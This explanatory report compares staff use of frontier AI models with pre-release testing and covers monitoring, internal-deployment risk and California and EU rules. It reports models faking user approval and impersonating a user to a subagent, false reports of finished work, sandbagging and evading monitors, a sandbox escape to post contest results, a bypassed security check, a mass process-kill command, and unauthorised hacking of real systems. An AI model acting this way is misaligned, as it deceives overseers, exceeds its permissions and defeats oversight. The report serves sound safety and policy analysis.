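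Monitoring still found cases of models faking a user's authorisation. In June, Mythos 5 had made up a message from a user confirming a change to an experiment, and then made the change. In September, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and made up a quotation from the user. In another session, one of its subagents refused to post a code review without an order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and introduced itself as that user, but a separate safety check blocked the attempt. Such cases appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 probably got round restrictions less often overall than Mythos 5 did.

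### Turning staff problems into a test

Anthropic can also compare models on the same real work with CoBench, a test built from technical problems that the company's engineers have already solved. The model gets the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood before the solution, and has to find the cause. Another model then compares its answer with the real one. For example, if a training run had slowed down one day in March, the model would see only what the engineers could have seen that day.

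This solves the problem of changing tasks, because every model gets the same ones. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to thezvi's summary of the company's August risk report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on these real problems, although it had scored slightly above it on Anthropic's index of benchmarks.

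CoBench results have also differed from staff opinion. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, but employees found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the test may be at fault, since Mythos 5.1 tended to investigate for less time on the same budget. That may be correct, but employees might also prefer a model because it is quicker or more pleasant to use, even if it finds the right cause less often. CoBench measures only diagnosis, not whether a model can decide which problems are worth working on, which is where METR found Mythos 5.1 weakest.

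Anthropic's autumn summaries also put more emphasis on simulated sessions. Anthropic (2026) describes about 4,100 of them in its online hub for model reports. In these sessions, another model looked for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including falsely claiming to have finished a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight. But Anthropic warns that these scores are mainly useful for comparing models. They can't be read as rates, so they don't replace a figure like 16 in 886.

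### Real work that benchmarks rank differently

In July, Anthropic had an early sign that models with similar benchmark scores aren't equally useful at work. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were statistically tied on its index, at 162.1 and 161.3. The company then gave each a budget of $10,000 and 24 hours to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, where it produced nothing for the last eight hours. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

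Three attempts, two of them with an early version, are too few to rank the models. But they fit what Anthropic said in June, that AI tends to do less well in real work than on well-specified tests. Anthropic knows this effect best from software engineering. In biology, Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered genuinely new. It also carried out plans after detecting flaws in them.

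METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic quotes in the September card, showed a similar gap. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where every attempt gets a clear score. METR thinks the model's training may have targeted similar tasks. It fell below expert level when carrying out and writing up open-ended research, and when reasoning about conceptual arguments. An Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had a similar impression. METR expects AI research to depend more on foresight and judgement than such contests do. That would help explain why employees who use a model every day see limits that its benchmark scores don't show.

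## What tests found that staff could not, and when staff should get a new model

Anthropic's employees used Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 heavily before their release in June 2026, but mostly for work such as engineering. That work is unlikely to have shown how the models would answer someone who was thinking about suicide, but planned tests did. Anthropic (2026) reports in the system card for the two models that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and that parts of its behaviour on child safety also needed work.

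Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and was working on them in training for later models. Companies that build their own apps on Fable 5 write their own system prompts, so their users might still get the worse answers. Staff who used the model in Claude Code would not have had the claude.ai prompt either, but they would have had little reason to bring up self-harm while fixing a program.

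### What office work leaves out

As with GPT-4o's flattery, the people most at risk from such answers were unlike the staff. A tester can write several hundred conversations involving at-risk users in advance. The user might be a teenager in some, and in others might hint at the problem for 20 messages before mentioning it.

Staff also have no reason to misuse a model in their ordinary work, and an employee who asks it for help with a biological weapon to see how it responds is red-teaming. Anthropic relied on planned tests, trials and outside experts to judge that Mythos 5 could save even specialists substantial time on known chemical and biological weapons. That is a dangerous ability rather than a failure, but Anthropic had to know about it before deciding which safeguards to put on the public version.

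Languages are a simpler case. Anthropic's card says the quality of Claude's answers varies by language. An employee who grew up speaking Yoruba will probably still write memos and code comments in English, because colleagues have to read them. A tester can translate the same 500 questions into 40 languages and compare the answers.

Tests can also show how far to trust the monitoring of staff sessions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without their noticing. It also sometimes got past the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. No employee would ask for this at work, and an employee would be unlikely to notice competent, unrequested sabotage. Developers rely on monitors to find what staff overlook, so a low number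 of flagged sessions is reassuring only if tests have shown that the monitors work. OpenAI adds that the evasion results came mainly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security restrictions.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it did poorly on alignment tests and was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services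 when this might be unsafe.

It isn't clear whether staff use helped to reveal the concerns. According to Zeff, researchers raised them during "internal testing", which could include ordinary work. But the specific evidence he got from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, came from alignment tests, and he mentions no complaints from employees. Few employees may have had access to the model, because OpenAI had recently begun to require models of this class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them.

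Staff can find failures like these, as Anthropic's 886 sessions showed, but it is much harder for them to notice that a failure has become more common. Suppose the rate of false reports of finished work doubled from the 1.8% in that sample to 3.6%. An 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 1,270 sessions with each version, by the formula used earlier to compare two versions of Claude Code. An employee running five sessions a day would need about 250 working days with each version. A test can run that many sessions in parallel and score them all by the same rule.

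After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release. The decision is also better evidence that the company kept that promise than its earlier system cards are, because this time it gave up a more capable model because of deception.

### Why staff use is already a deployment

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while working for staff. Many developers' safety policies once concentrated on testing a model before its public release, an approach that METR says suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. Tests run after staff start using a model come too late to prevent any of these harms.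 METR therefore recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum. It points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

Staff can also give a model access to systems and files that customers can't. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists training systems, safety tests, security controls and the model's own weights. If an engineer asks a model to tidy up the code that prepares training data, the model could change what its successor learns. The guide warns that such changes could compound over time and be hard to detect. It recommends that whenever developers give staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, they write a risk report arguing why it is safe to use.

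Apollo Research, a safety organisation, is also concerned about secrecy. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it says that outside researchers understand internally deployed systems least, because the company that built them may be the only user. It acknowledges that there is little information about how companies use these systems, and treats that as a problem in itself. The hidden period can be long, as when OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it.

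### The argument for early, monitored use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) accepts that pre-release tests are essential but argues that no fixed set of them can anticipate everything a model will do. Its example is an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In the spring, the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring, saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured, and withdrew access.

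In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit them publicly, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model got around a security check that had blocked it and told the user it was doing so.

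These examples are weaker evidence for staff use than Anthropic's two clear cases with Mythos Preview. The contest entry came during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI describes the other case only as a "scenario", so neither clearly came from an employee's ordinary work. But both examples support OpenAI's broader point that its standard tests were too short to show what a persistent model would do after hours of obstacles.

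Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps that are each acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access.

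METR wants tests before widespread use, and OpenAI's early use was limited, so the two disagree less than it may seem. They still disagree about how much the tests can show in advance and how much damage a small trial could do.

A smaller trial reduces the damage but also makes failures harder to find. Suppose a model fails seriously in one session in 10,000. A company whose staff run 100,000 sessions a week should expect ten such failures in the first week. If only 50 employees have the model and each runs five sessions a day, they run 1,250 sessions in a working week. They have about a 12% chance of seeing the failure that week, and would need 24 weeks for a 95% chance.

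A better approach is to make each failure less harmful, for example by giving the model copies of files instead of the originals and stopping it automatically when it crosses a boundary. Staff then find as many deletions in the same number of sessions, but the deletions do less damage. This doesn't work for every failure. A model with no access to public websites can't post internal material on them, so the company would learn about that failure only after giving the model access.

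### Test environments can fail too

Testing a model before staff use it is safer only if the test is contained, and several tests in 2026 were not. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is standard in such exercises, the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack, so in this respect the tests were more dangerous than office work.

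Anthropic's other tests had not shown that the models might behave this badly. When Anthropic later recreated part of the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. At those rates, a handful of runs of the right test would have revealed the failure. But Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

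Anthropic was also slow to notice one of the incidents, which took place in January 2026. It found the incident only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve internet access, but found no other case as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations. It had been monitoring its employees' coding agents, but for tests it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

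More monitoring of the same kind might not have been enough. Anthropic found that one type of offline monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. The monitor caught the other incidents. It might make the same error if a model reasoned this way during staff work.

Other organisations had similar trouble. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models in its hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to stop any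 run that goes outside its limits.

### How long developers now make staff wait

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, already covered internal work in April 2025. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back its largest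 planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI's new alignment evaluation before staff use was part of the same effort. In September, Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe during internal development as well as at release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

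OpenAI can learn something about staff use without giving staff the model. It ran Astra in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from employees' use of Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The simulation covers far more real work than a typical test, but like Anthropic's replay for Mythos Preview, it uses tasks that employees chose for older models.

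Anthropic has moved more gradually. In August, it insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

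On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. The check before staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools lasted 24 hours.

The extra time should help with rare failures. If a team could repeat the roughly 2,300 sessions of Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview every day, it would complete about 32,200 in 14 days. It would then have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in about 10,700 sessions. After one day, it would have the same chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in about 770. The wait helps much less with failures that the tests don't provoke, because 14 days of short tasks won't show what a model does after ten hours of work.

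A wait also delays some discoveries. Capabilities researchers tend to need long sessions and access to expensive systems, the same conditions under which Mythos Preview failed. If nobody does comparable work during the 14 days, those failures will appear on day 15 instead of day 1. Anthropic would gain more from the wait if a small group of staff spent it using the model for long, difficult tasks on copies of the real systems, under live monitoring.

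### Models that never leave the company

In November 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, a report by Axios, said that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

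Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse by customers. But staff, who can give the model the most access, would still use it, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Outsiders would also be unable to look for failures. Customers noticed the caching fault in Claude Code when neither staff nor tests had. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies often make improvements when problems become visible to the public, and that internal use lacks this pressure.

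Commercial motives could lead to the same result. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* predicts that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. The most capable models would then get the least outside testing.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review whether their safeguards are adequate before they decide to use a model extensively inside the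 company.

They must then send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An analysis for the California Legislature gives the timing as every three months or "another reasonable schedule". Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text.

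The European Union's rules are less clear. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess the dangers of developing and using them, but it doesn't specify whether use by the provider's own staff counts. The code of practice that accompanies the Act does count staff use. Companies that sign the code must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or test other models.

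These rules would reveal little about most of the failures that staff encounter. SB 53's duties on internal use concern catastrophic risk, and a model that falsely reports a finished task, or shuts down a colleague's evaluations, would rarely pose a risk close to one that serious. The summaries also go to the state rather than to the public. Neither state law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer can decide how much testing to do before staff get a model, but it has to do what its published framework says. If the framework promised a 14-day wait, giving staff the model on day 3 would break the law.
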